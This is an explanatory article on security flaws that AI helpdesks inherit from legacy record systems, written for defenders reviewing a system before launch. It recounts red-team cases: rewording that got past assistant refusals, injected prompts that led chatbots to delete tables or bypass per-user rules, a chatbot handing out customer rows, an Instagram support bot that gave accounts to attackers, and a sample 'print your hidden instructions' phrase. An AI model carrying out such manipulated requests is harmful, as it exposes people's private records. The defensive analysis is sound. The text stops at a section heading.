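# AI helpdesks on legacy systems with sensitive records: inherited security flaws and what to review before launch

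## What an AI helpdesk adds to a system that already holds records

An AI helpdesk is a chat assistant that runs on a language model, answers users' questions and can look up or change their records. The records are usually much older than the assistant. A pension office, for example, may have kept its members' files in the same database for twenty years and later added a website so that people could check a payment without phoning. The website and database together are the legacy system. The assistant is added to this system and draws its answers from it.

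An inherited flaw is a security flaw that existed in the legacy system before the assistant was added and is still there after launch. Whether the assistant makes such a flaw easier to reach depends on how the system's parts connect.

An invented pension office serves as the example throughout. It keeps the addresses, bank details and payment histories of 400,000 members, along with medical documents for those who retired early on health grounds. Members have logged in to its website for years, and the office now wants to add a chat window there.

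### One question, there and back

A retired bus driver logs in and asks why the March payment was smaller than February's. Answering this harmless question takes every part of the system.

The chat window is part of the web page and runs in the driver's browser. It sends the typed text to the office's server with a session token, a long random value that the browser received at login and that the server uses to recognise the driver on every later request. The window provides no protection, because a user can view its requests with the developer tools in any modern browser, alter them and send them again. A length limit or greyed-out button in the window therefore restricts only people who use the window as intended.

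On the other side, the office or its contractor runs a program called the chat server. It matches the session token to the driver's member number, fetches the earlier messages of the conversation and assembles one long text. The text starts with the office's standing instructions (be polite, give no tax advice), then lists the backend functions that the assistant may use, with a line or two on each, and ends with the conversation and the new question. The server sends all of this to the language model, which in many set-ups runs on another company's machines.

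The model takes in text and produces text. It contains no pension records and has no connection to the database. Besides an answer, it can produce a tool call, which is a request to run a named backend function with given arguments. Here the tool call names the payment-history function and gives February and March as the months. The tool call is also text, in a format the developers fixed, and it has no effect until the chat server reads it and runs the function.

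The function is part of the backend, the server-side functions and databases behind a web page or chat window. The pension office's website has used the same function for years to fill its payments page. Much of the appeal of an AI helpdesk is that nobody has to rebuild anything. The chat server logs in to the backend with either the driver's own rights or an account of its own, and the difference matters a great deal. The backend returns two lines of figures, which show that the March payment was 40 euros lower and include a code for a changed deduction.

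The driver would not understand the code, so the chat server sends the figures to the model, which produces a second tool call, this time to search the retrieval index. This index is a searchable copy of documents from which the assistant draws passages for its answers. A program builds it by cutting the office's leaflets and circulars into short passages. In most designs, it then computes a long row of numbers for each passage, so that passages on similar subjects get similar rows. The search converts the question into numbers by the same method and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. Here it finds a paragraph in a circular about a rise in health insurance contributions on 1 March.

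The model uses the figures and the paragraph in its input to produce the answer. The chat server may filter the answer before sending it to the chat window. The server also saves the exchange in the transcript store, the database of conversations with the assistant. Developers often store the results of tool calls there too, to help trace errors. When they do, the transcript store holds a second copy of the driver's payment figures.

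The driver saw one question and one answer, but the model ran three times and the chat server carried out two tool calls. The chat server, not the model, identified the driver from the session token, and only the backend could have refused the figures to someone else. The model produced the text that determined which function ran and with which arguments.

### The vocabulary

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send input to it or get data out of it. The pension office's attack surface already included its login page and public enquiry form. The chat window adds a point that is slightly awkward to secure, because it has to accept whatever people type. The old forms expected input in a certain format, so a date field, for example, can reject anything that is not a date.

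Authentication establishes who somebody is, as when the bus driver enters a password. Authorisation determines what that person may see or do, as when the backend lets the driver open one file out of 400,000 and refuses the rest. A user logs in once, but the backend has to authorise every request for a record. It usually does this with an ownership check, which tests whether the person asking may see or change that particular record.

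Without that check, the system has an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), which lets a user open other people's records by changing an identifier. For example, the bus driver could replace the member number in a request with a neighbour's and see the neighbour's payments. This doesn't require a leaked password or any mistake by the neighbour.

A service account is a login that belongs to a program, and it often has access to everyone's records. The job that prints annual statements, for instance, has to read every member's file. If an outsider can get such a program to use its broad permissions on the outsider's behalf, engineers call the program a confused deputy.

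Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, such as a chat message saying that the office's rules no longer apply and that the assistant should print its hidden instructions. It is called indirect when the text is in a record or document that the model reads. A guardrail is a filter or instruction meant to stop the assistant from accepting or producing certain content, such as a filter that blocks any answer containing a bank account number. Guardrails act on the text of the conversation, whereas an ownership check acts on the request for the record, whatever route that request has taken.

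### Flaws that were there first

A system can expose sensitive records even without an AI assistant. *Researchers Discover ‘Worst Possible’ Data Leak On Income Tax E-Filing Portal* (Rizwan, 2025) describes how two security researchers, Viral and Akshay, found a flaw in the e-filing portal of India's Income Tax Department while filing their own tax returns in September 2025. They noticed in the background traffic that the browser kept sending the user's PAN, the permanent account number that identifies each Indian taxpayer, in requests that should not have needed it after login. When they replaced their own PAN with a friend's in one of those requests, the server returned the friend's full tax record.

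The friend received no one-time password and no notification, because the portal used one-time passwords only at login. Authentication worked as designed, but the server did not check authorisation and used whatever PAN the browser sent as the key to the record. An intruder could log in under their own name, as anyone with a PAN could, and then request someone else's record. The portal's extra security settings, such as a second login step, did not help because the intruder never logged in as the taxpayer whose record they requested. Finding a valid PAN was not very hard either, since PANs follow a predictable format.

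According to Rizwan, the portal exposed dates of birth, home addresses, salaries, employers, every linked bank account and typically five years of past tax returns. On the day the researchers discovered the flaw, the portal's statistics page listed 135,027,928 registered accounts. All of them were within reach, but nobody has shown how many, if any, an outsider opened. The researchers suspect that someone exploited the flaw earlier, but their only evidence is their own observations. One of them found it in about six minutes, knowing only that the portal had a leak somewhere. They reported it in late September and say that it no longer worked by 1 October.

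In such a case, the server should take the user's identity from the authenticated session and ignore any identity in the request. A designer of an AI helpdesk faces the same choice at each tool call, where either the chat server fills in the member number from the session or the model fills it in from the conversation.

Nine months earlier, a case closer to the invented office had come up at the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation (EPFO), which manages retirement savings for workers in India's organised sector. According to BOOM's *How a Security Flaw in EPFO’s System Leaked Pensioners’ Data*, the researcher Nilabh Rajpooth was looking through archived copies of EPFO pages when a link led to a spreadsheet of pensioners whose payments had stalled. Its web address ended in a regional office's code, and changing the code opened other offices' spreadsheets, with phone numbers, full addresses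 and pension order numbers. Rajpooth found at least 15,000 people's records in one go, but the full extent is unclear because the EPFO has more than 200 offices. The flaw was worse in kind than the tax portal's because the site let anyone in, though it was far smaller in scale. The data was also unusually useful for fraud, since people whose pensions have stopped are waiting for a call from the pension office, and a swindler with the spreadsheet could pose as that office. The EPFO fixed the flaw within two days of Rajpooth's report.

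Some repairs take longer. UMANG, an Indian government portal and app, has since 2017 gathered more than 2,400 public services in one place. In July 2026 Akshay C.S. and Viral Vaghela, apparently the pair who had found the tax flaw, told The Hindu that it had serious faults. Tamil Murasu's *உமாங் செயலி பாதுகாப்புக் குறைபாடு* (2026) reports their findings that Aadhaar numbers, which identify India's residents, were visible without encryption and that data from the EPFO service was at risk. That service alone had handled over 400 million transactions in three months. An attacker might have been able to change account details and divert money, though there was no evidence of financial loss.

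The responsible ministry acknowledged the faults and encrypted the data. The researchers said that a simple workaround still gave access and called the encryption "flawed and inadequate", in the wording of SuperKalam's *User data exposed due to flaws in UMANG portal*, an exam-preparation site's summary of The Hindu's report. Encryption protects data only from people who lack the key, so it does not restrict access if a server decrypts a record for whoever requests it. It is not public whether this was the problem at UMANG, or exactly what type the original flaws were, so it would be wrong to count them as another IDOR. Another researcher, Karan Saini, confirmed that the original flaws were significant.

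UMANG is relevant to AI helpdesks because it is also a newer front end placed over many older services. According to Ease My Prep's *UMANG portal flaws exposed user data across hundreds of services, researchers find* (2026), another summary of the same report, the faults came from the portal's own architecture and had probably existed for years. One researcher said that "almost everything is broken by design". A shared front end can therefore add its own weaknesses and put the records of many services at risk at once, even if the databases behind it were sound.

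Flaws can remain after they are reported. In July 2026, a researcher flagged faults in ECINET, the Election Commission of India's app. Three months later, India's computer emergency response team had confirmed one fix and many critical vulnerabilities remained open, according to Hindustan Times' *ECINET flaws were flagged to poll body, cyber-security agency CERT-In in July* (2026). An organisation that adds an assistant before such flaws are fixed is building on a system with vulnerabilities it has already been told about.

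### How common is this?

These cases all come from one country, and a handful of people found them by looking for flaws. They show that systems with very sensitive records can have very simple flaws, but they can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are.

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, ranks broken access control first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), as it did in the previous edition. This category covers weaknesses that let users act outside their permissions, including IDOR. The ranking draws on test data for more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of the tested applications had one or more of the 40 weaknesses that OWASP classes as broken access control.

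The ranking depends on how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness and how much damage follows, as well as on prevalence. The top category can therefore have a slightly lower figure than cryptographic failures, which rank fourth at 3.80%. The tax portal case suggests that an IDOR is easy to exploit and can do serious damage.

The 3.73% is an average for a whole category of flaws, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular pension system has a missing ownership check. OWASP's *A01:2021* (2021) gave an average incidence of 3.81% for the category but a maximum of 55.97%. OWASP also warns that its data mostly reflects what the industry can test automatically, and missing ownership checks are hard to test that way. A scanner that requests a member's summary and receives a well-formed one can't detect that it belongs to the wrong member unless someone has first specified who owns which records.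 The true figure for this flaw could well be higher than the averages suggest, though the data doesn't show by how much. The counting method also hides scale, because an application with four instances of a weakness counts the same as one with 4,000.

The ranking gives an organisation with an old system good reason to look for missing ownership checks, but it is weak evidence of whether any are missing.

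### The pension office before launch

The invented office has never looked. If it did, it would find five weaknesses, all of them older than the helpdesk.

The most serious flaw is in a function that returns a one-page summary of a member's file, with address, bank account and monthly payment. The function checks that the requester is logged in, but not that the summary is theirs. Nobody has noticed, because the website only requests the summary of the member viewing the page. The Indian tax portal had the same flaw on a larger scale.

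Staff also write case notes, and members who claim early retirement send in medical reports. Both are for staff only and don't appear on the public website. But a service account can read all of them in full, because someone set it up years ago for a program that copies complete files to an archive. That access is reasonable for the archiving program, but not for a public-facing program that a developer in a hurry sets up with the same account.

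The shared drive holds 60,000 documents, from leaflets and circulars to old, forgotten spreadsheets, and 1,200 of them (2%) are open to all staff by mistake. One might be a list of members whose pensions a divorce court is dividing. So far the mistake has been close to harmless because a clerk would have to know the right folder to find such a list, but a good search function would remove that obstacle.

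The public enquiry form requires no login, so anyone can enter a member number and a message, which the old software stores in that member's file. A clerk who reads an odd message there recognises that it came from a stranger and ignores it, but a language model receives it in the same input as its instructions and the rest of the file. The model may therefore follow instructions that the stranger wrote, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

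The last weakness is in the password reset. When a member enters an email address, the old web page compares it with the address on file. If they match, the page calls a backend function, which sends a reset link to whatever address it receives. The function does not repeat the check, so a request that reaches it without going through the old page is never checked. Real systems also put checks in the user's browser or web page when they belong on the server. Rizwan reports that in the Indian tax portal, the user's browser ended expired sessions and the server did not enforce the logout.

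No member has yet complained about any of the five. The team buying the helpdesk has budgeted for the model, the chat window and guardrails, but has not scheduled any tests of the functions behind them.

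## How a flaw in the old system is reached through the chat

A few weeks after launch, the bus driver asks the pension office's assistant for the one-page summary of a member's file and types a neighbour's member number. The summary function checks whether the user is logged in, but not whether the file is theirs. This flaw is years older than the assistant. Whether the neighbour's address and bank account appear in the driver's browser depends on what each part of the system does with that number.

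### From the sentence to the record

The model receives the driver's sentence and a description of each tool. For the summary function, the description might give a name, a line on what the function returns and one argument, the member number. The function has always needed this number, but the old website's page filled it in, and no developer expected users to choose it.

The model then produces a tool call, naming the function whose description fits the request and copying the number the driver gave into the argument. Nothing in this step checks that the number is the driver's own. If the standing instructions limit the assistant to the user's own file, the model may well refuse, but rewording the request can change the result.

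Next, the chat server reads the tool call. It has the driver's own member number from the session, so it could replace the neighbour's number with that. It could also pass on whatever the model wrote, which is simpler to build because the server can then handle all tool arguments the same way.

The call finally reaches the backend function, and the ownership check belongs here, just before the function reads the record. The website, the assistant and any program that the office adds later all have to go through this function. If only the chat server makes the check, the record stays open by every other route. The function needs to know which record the call is for and which user it is for, and the user's identity must come from the session, never from the conversation. (A chat server that logs in with a service account may not pass on the user's identity at all.)

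The function has to look up whether the user has a registered right to the requested file. Only checking that the user's number matches the one on the file would be too strict for a pension office, because widows ask about a late spouse's pension and some members have a guardian. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) recommends a check of this kind, in which the application searches for a requested record only among those the current user may see.

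A filter on the finished answer can't replace the check, because by the time the filter runs, the neighbour's bank details have already entered the model's input and perhaps the transcript store.

### Asking for another member's number

The invented office has none of these protections. The model copies the number, the chat server passes it on, and the function confirms that the caller is logged in and returns the neighbour's summary. The model then rewrites the summary as two friendly sentences. The driver has not tricked the model, and every part has worked as built. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe this as the usual case, in which the model passes an outsider's input to a component that already has the flaw.

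A researcher published a real example in November 2025. A public chatbot took an order number from the user's message and passed it to a lookup function, which returned the order without checking whether the user had logged in or had placed the order. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and full shipping details, sometimes for several orders in one reply. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern and nothing limited the number of questions, so anyone with patience could have worked through them.

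The identifier may be sent separately from the user's message. *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, by the security firm Praetorian, describes a test of an internal chat assistant that received an account number in a separate field with each request. The testers kept the text the same and tried account numbers from 1 to 57. They sent each request five times because a model's replies vary. The assistant returned summaries of many other users' conversations, some with names.

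The assistant declined plain requests for the conversation history, so the testers reworded them as an analysis exercise. The rewording got them past the refusals, but changing the number brought up someone else's conversation. With an ownership check, the same wording would have returned only the testers' own chats. This flaw was in the connection between the new chat application and its AI backend, so it was not strictly an inherited flaw, although the missing check was the same.

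### A check that stayed in the old page

The office's password reset is harder to protect because people who have forgotten a password cannot log in. The chat server therefore has no session to take a member number from, and the system has to start with whatever the person claims.

The old web page compared email addresses before it called the reset function, which makes no such check itself. If the office's network accepts calls to this function only from the office's own servers, then the page was the only way to reach it for years, and the missing check did no harm.

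Forgotten passwords cause a large share of the office's phone calls, so the helpdesk's developer gives the model the reset function as a tool with two arguments, a member number and an email address. A stranger opens the chat, gives the bus driver's member number, claims to have changed email provider and types a new address. The model fills in both arguments. The call comes from the chat server, which is one of the office's own machines, and the function sends the reset link to the stranger.

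Once the stranger has set a new password and logged in, the system treats them as the bus driver, so even a correct ownership check would let them see the payment history.

The old check is still in the code of a page that the assistant doesn't use, so the developer may never have known about it. Old pages often contain other rules that the assistant can bypass in the same way, such as a limit on attempts or a waiting period before payments go to a new bank account.

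The direct fix is to put the comparison into the function. The office could go further and remove the email address from the function's arguments. The function would then take a member number and send the link to the address on file, so a stranger couldn't supply a different one. Members who have lost access to their old mailbox would need another way back in, perhaps a letter to their home address. That is slow and annoying, and avoiding such delays is a large part of the appeal of automated account recovery.

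### The Instagram account recovery case

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that sent password reset links to the wrong people. Instagram's owner, Meta, described the flaw in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska. People who were locked out of their accounts could ask the tool, called High Touch Support, to email them a reset link. The system did not properly verify that the address they gave matched the one on the account, so it sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the account instead of rejecting the requests.

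A video that attackers shared on Telegram shows the process. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker appears to have used a VPN to make the connection seem to come from near the target's home town. The attacker then started a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker reset the password. TechCrunch verified that the mailbox in the video had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*.

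The code proved that the attacker could read the new mailbox, but not who owned the Instagram account. Dan Moore, an identity specialist quoted in CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot*, said the bot confirmed that the new address was valid but verified nothing about who was asking.

The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the company's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Attackers could therefore use the flaw for about six weeks. Intruders could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, but Meta wrote that it did not know what information, if any, they had accessed. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, added that intruders might also have got into connected Facebook and Threads accounts.

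Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It could stop the Instagram takeover because the attacker had to log in as the victim, unlike in an intrusion into the Indian tax portal. Meta wrote that an intruder with a new password could log in only if the account holder had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reported that the attackers themselves said their method failed against accounts with this protection, and they had little reason to play down their own method. However, CPO Magazine reports that some victims claimed the chatbot bypassed the second step.

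#### What the numbers count

The Maine filing gives a total of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta explains that the state's figure of 37 counts users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an unauthorised party had probably entered. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of these users may have been recovering their own accounts. The total presumably follows the same rule. If so, it leaves out any victims whose two-factor authentication failed.

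The larger figure comes from internal Meta documents that The New York Times saw. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the incident affected roughly 34,000 accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of these, gaining access to personal data, and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The 20,000 figure closely matches the Maine figure. What happened to the other 14,000 or so isn't public. Perhaps the tool sent links for them but two-factor authentication kept the attackers out, though that is only a guess.

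#### The fixes

On the day of the discovery, Meta disabled the tool, removed the vulnerable code path from production and cancelled the reset links that had come from it. It also put all potentially affected accounts behind a mandatory security checkpoint and told their owners to set new passwords. In the Nebraska letter, Meta promised to correct the email check before relaunching the tool and said it was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. By 12 June it was telling users it had fixed the bug.

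Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday, 1 June, that the problem was fixed. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority reported that some users suspected Meta had closed only the front end and left the backend unchanged. Nobody has confirmed this. Such a mistake would be easy to make, because switching off a chat tool closes one route to a faulty function but doesn't repair it.

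### Was it the code or the decision?

Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". Stone told the Times that some backend checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

Meta's reading explains why the attack needed so little cunning. The programmer Willison (2026), one of Meta's critics, remarked in *1st June 2026* that it hardly counted as prompt injection. A flawless model that passed on the address exactly as the user gave it would have produced the same result. Meta's reading also explains why an ordinary code change could close the hole. If a function compares two addresses and refuses the request when they differ, no wording in the chat will make them match. In line with this reading, the internal documents show that Meta decided to leave all its products on and pause only one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords.

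One missing comparison was enough to hand over whole accounts to anyone who asked, which critics attribute to the decision to give a public chatbot power over account recovery. Willison objected that the bot could "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* described the case as a sign of the extreme risk of handing critical functions to a chatbot. Meta had announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts a few months earlier. The Next Web argued that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity.

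That last argument is slightly too favorable to human agents. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can also talk human support staff into giving them access to someone else's account. Automation also helps people who are locked out. Meta says its automated support agents contributed to a 30% increase in the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts in 2025.

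The security specialist Bruce Schneier makes the broadest claim in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026). He expected that Meta had blocked this particular tactic, but wrote that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. His claim is too broad if the service only needs to check whether two email addresses match, because a few lines of code can do that reliably. It is much stronger for people who no longer have their old mailbox. To help them, a recovery service must at some point accept a new address on other evidence. If a language model evaluates that evidence, an attacker can keep trying different stories to get the new address accepted.

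The missing check made the takeovers possible, and connecting the chatbot to account recovery let so many people attempt them. Meta told Nebraska in its letter that the faulty check was in Instagram's recovery entry point, but did not say how old that code was or whether an older page had once made the comparison. The flaw therefore had a similar effect to the pension office's reset flaw, but it may have had a different cause, and the faulty code may not have been older than the assistant.

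### Database injection through the model's arguments

Many old systems have another flaw that an assistant can reach, SQL injection. Programs usually query a database in a language called SQL. Suppose an old search function builds its query by pasting a surname into a line of SQL. Someone who enters SQL instead of a surname can then change what the query does. Programmers have long had a good remedy, the parameterised query. The developer writes the query in advance, and the database receives the surname separately, as a value that it never executes.

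When an assistant uses the old search function, the model writes the surname argument. A developer may assume that this text is safe because it arrives from the office's own chat server, but its contents depend on what an outsider typed. The parameterised query still solves the problem.

Parameterized queries no longer protect the database when the model writes the whole query, because there is no fixed query into which the user's input can be inserted as data. The user's request then shapes the SQL itself. Some chatbots work this way so they can answer questions that nobody planned for.

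Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, built a small job-listing site with a chatbot, using Langchain, a toolkit that connects language models to databases. The chatbot's database login could open every table and run any kind of command. With the toolkit's default instructions, the chatbot deleted tables, altered records and printed the list of users when simply asked to.

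The researchers then added written rules. One restricted the model to reading data, and a crude attempt to delete a table failed. But a longer message that imitated the log of an earlier, successful deletion got past the rule because the model continued the pattern. Another rule limited answers to the current user's own records. The model added that condition to its queries at first, but dropped it when the user claimed to be somebody else. The team ran each attack 30 times on GPT-3.5, and all five attacks that went directly through the chat succeeded every time. They also tried the attacks on six other models of the period, and nearly all the attacks worked on the models that were stable enough to run the chatbot.

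Pedro and colleagues proposed four defences:

- restricting what the chatbot's database login may do;
- having a program rewrite each query before it runs, for instance so that it covers only the user's own rows;
- having a second model inspect the query;
- loading the user's own data into the prompt beforehand, so that the model needs no query for it.

Rewriting the query is in effect an ownership check for SQL, and unlike the written rules it does not depend on the model's cooperation.

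Models have become harder to fool since then. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, though they did not try to refine them. But an attacker may not need to fool the model. In Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026), a tester describes finding a client's development chatbot open to the internet. The tester spent an hour on prompt injection without success. But the chatbot's replies revealed that it turned requests into SQL for other agents to run, and they listed the tables those agents could open. When the tester asked for an entire customer table, the chatbot replied that the table was too large to display and offered the first 100 rows. The tester accepted and received the rows, which contained highly sensitive customer data.

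*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that translate questions into queries, still lists injection among the threats. It recommends parameterised queries, read-only execution and validation of the output. Read-only execution would have stopped Pedro and colleagues' chatbot from deleting the tables, but it would not have kept the 100 rows private, since the tester only read them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian add that an application should allow access only to listed tables and analyse the structure of each query before running it.

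Even a query that passes all these tests can contribute to a leak. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that individually legitimate queries can together disclose something that no single query would reveal, and that conventional access controls may miss this. Suppose the pension office's assistant could calculate totals. Someone asks for the combined monthly pension of 40 retired drivers from one depot and gets 52,000 euros, then asks for the same total without one particular driver and gets 50,700 euros. Neither total reveals anyone's pension on its own, but the difference shows that this driver receives 1,300 euros a month.

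Fixed functions with few arguments avoid most of this, but *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that they require developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This may seriously restrict a tool that analyses company data. A pension helpdesk mostly answers the same few dozen questions about payments, addresses and forms, so it has little reason to let the model write SQL.

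### What the chat changes for an attacker

An attacker can often use these flaws without an assistant. Anyone able to edit a browser's requests could change the member number in a request for the office's summary page, as the researchers did with the PAN in the Indian tax portal. The chat is often a worse route for such an attacker. The old function returns the exact record each time, whereas the model may refuse, and its answers vary so much that Praetorian's testers sent every request five times.

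The chat helps people who lack that skill. The Next Web notes that thieves of valuable Instagram names used to need phishing, access to the victim's email account or a bribed telecom insider to transfer the victim's phone number, but in 2026 they needed only a short conversation. An assistant can also reveal information that an attacker would otherwise have to work out, as Black Lantern Security's tester found when the chatbot listed its own tables.

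A skilled attacker is drawn mainly to the assistant's position inside the network. Some backend functions accept any call from the organisation's own machines, which include the chat server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this with TicketOracle, a concert information site they built for the test. Its administrative functions accepted calls only from the computer they ran on. The assistant ran on the same computer and had a tool that could fetch any web address. In the chat, the attacker asked the assistant to fetch the internal address of those functions.

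The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, running each attack ten times on each model. Without protective instructions, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 disclosed user records every time, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did so seven times. GPT-oss never disclosed the records, but it carried out a forbidden change, such as deleting a user, in all ten attempts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack. Listing the permitted addresses in the instructions stopped every direct attack on all seven models.

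These figures show that, with identical code behind the chat, the safety of the records depended on which model the operator had chosen. They don't show how common the problem is, because the site was vulnerable by design. Like TicketOracle's administrative functions, the pension office's reset function relies on outsiders being unable to call it.

Older monitoring may also miss the attack. The office's website might raise an alarm when one browser requests many different members' files, but requests made through the assistant all come from the chat server, which legitimately opens thousands of files a day. A filter that looks for fragments of SQL will also miss the attack, because the sign of it is in an ordinary sentence. There is little direct evidence on how often monitoring misses such attacks. The Instagram attacks went on for about six weeks before Meta discovered them, but the company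 has not published what its monitoring recorded during that period.

The office can restore its old alarm by logging the user's session with every tool call and counting the different files requested in each session. This won't work for password resets, because the person asking has not logged in. For those, the office would have to look for other signs, such as the same new email address in requests for several members' accounts.

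## Whose permissions the assistant uses

Every call from the chat server to the backend must use an account. The pension office's developer can make the calls under the account of the bus driver who is asking, or give the chat server its own service account. This choice determines how much of the database a successful request can reach, and the wrong choice can do more harm than the missing check in the summary function.

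### The compiler and the billing file

The danger is much older than language models. In a short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, the engineer Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file. It was, so the notes overwrote the billing records.

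The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy found that the obvious fixes failed. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the notes had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy wrote that the compiler then "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for each file.

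Tymshare's engineers first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit the holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, so a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't pass that file to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

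An AI helpdesk with a service account has the same weakness as the Tymshare compiler. When the bus driver supplies a member number, as the Tymshare user supplied a file name, the backend checks the helpdesk account's permissions, not the driver's.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways in which AI agents, meaning language models that can act through tools, differ from Hardy's case. A model's decisions depend on the prompt and partly on chance. The authority to act passes through several parties, such as the user, the operator and other services. And the harmful request can arrive inside a document or an email instead of as a direct command. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. For these reasons, the model is a poor place for the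 check that the compiler lacked.

### Service account or user-bound credential

With a service account, the chat server stores one password or key and uses it for every member. Developers may choose this because the office already has such an account and its old backend may accept nothing else from a program. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity, that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working.

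However, the backend no longer receives the member's identity unless the chat server sends it separately. The backend's log also lists the same program for every file, which makes a leak hard to trace.

The alternative is a user-bound credential, a token that lets the assistant do only what the signed-in user may do. The chat server attaches the driver's token to each call, and the backend applies the same rules as on the website. If the driver's login can't open a medical report there, the assistant can't open one either, however the driver words the request.

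This comes close to Hardy's remedy, because the request carries the authority of the person who made it. But unlike a true capability, the token identifies the driver and not the file, so the model can still combine the driver's token with a neighbour's member number. An ownership check has to catch the mismatch, and the office's summary function doesn't have one.

### How much each choice exposes

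A little set notation makes the difference measurable. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, draw permissions as a network of links. A user has a link to their own calendar but none to another user's, while the agent has links of its own. For the pension office, three sets of data are enough:

- E(u) is what user u may see under the office's rules.
- B(u) is what the backend returns to u's own login, whatever request that login sends.
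- S is what the service account can read.

In a sound system, the backend returns only data that the user has a right to see. The inherited flaw is that the backend also returns data the user has no right to. If the assistant uses the user's own credential, the chat exposes at most this extra data, all of which anyone who can edit a browser's requests could already get through the website. If the assistant uses a service account and nothing checks each request against the user's permissions, the chat exposes all the data that the account can read and the user has no right to.

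For the bus driver, E(u) is one file, the driver's own, without the staff-only case notes. Because of the faulty summary function, B(u) is that file plus one-page summaries of the other 399,999 members. The archiving program's service account can read all 400,000 full files, including every case note and medical report. If the developer reuses that account and gives the model a tool that fetches files, the driver can get information from any of them by asking the assistant.

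| How the assistant logs in | Exposed while the summary function is faulty | Exposed after the office repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| User-bound credential | 399,999 summaries | nothing |
| Service account, no check per request | 399,999 full files, plus the staff notes on the driver | the same |

The repair does not help in the bottom row because an ownership check compares the record with the caller's rights, and the caller here is the service account, which has a right to every file. An office that reuses that account's password for the assistant could therefore fix its oldest and worst flaw before launch and still expose more than it did before.

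The exposure can also fall to nothing with a service account if the backend receives the member number from the session and checks it on every request. But the developers then have to put this check in front of every function, including any they add later. If they miss one, that function returns whatever the service account can read. With a user-bound credential, the same mistake exposes only what the backend already leaks to an ordinary logged-in user. This is the main argument for user-bound credentials, and it is a strong one for a system that holds medical reports.

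The same reasoning applies to changes to records. An assistant using a service account that can write to every file could mistakenly redirect anyone's pension. A user-bound credential limits any damage to changes the backend would accept from the driver.

### When the user is somebody else: ServiceNow

A user-bound credential only helps if the person in the chat is the user it names. In October 2025, the security researcher Aaron Costello reported a way to impersonate any user in ServiceNow's AI agents. Large organisations use ServiceNow's software for support tickets and equipment orders. Costello's employer, AppOmni, named the flaw BodySnatcher, and it is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-12420.

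ServiceNow already had a chatbot, Virtual Agent, before it added AI agents. Virtual Agent identifies what a message is about and starts a matching procedure, such as a password reset, that a developer wrote in advance and that it can't depart from. Customers can connect it to outside platforms such as Slack, and each connection has a settings record called a provider. The provider specifies how the outside program proves that it may connect and how ServiceNow finds the account of the person writing.

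ServiceNow added new providers for its AI agents that relied on these older mechanisms, and it configured them badly. The outside program had to present a fixed secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to all its customers. The provider then identified the person's account using only an email address. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's address could therefore send messages as that administrator, bypassing the customer's single sign-on and multi-factor authentication.

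#### A small flaw until agents could act on it

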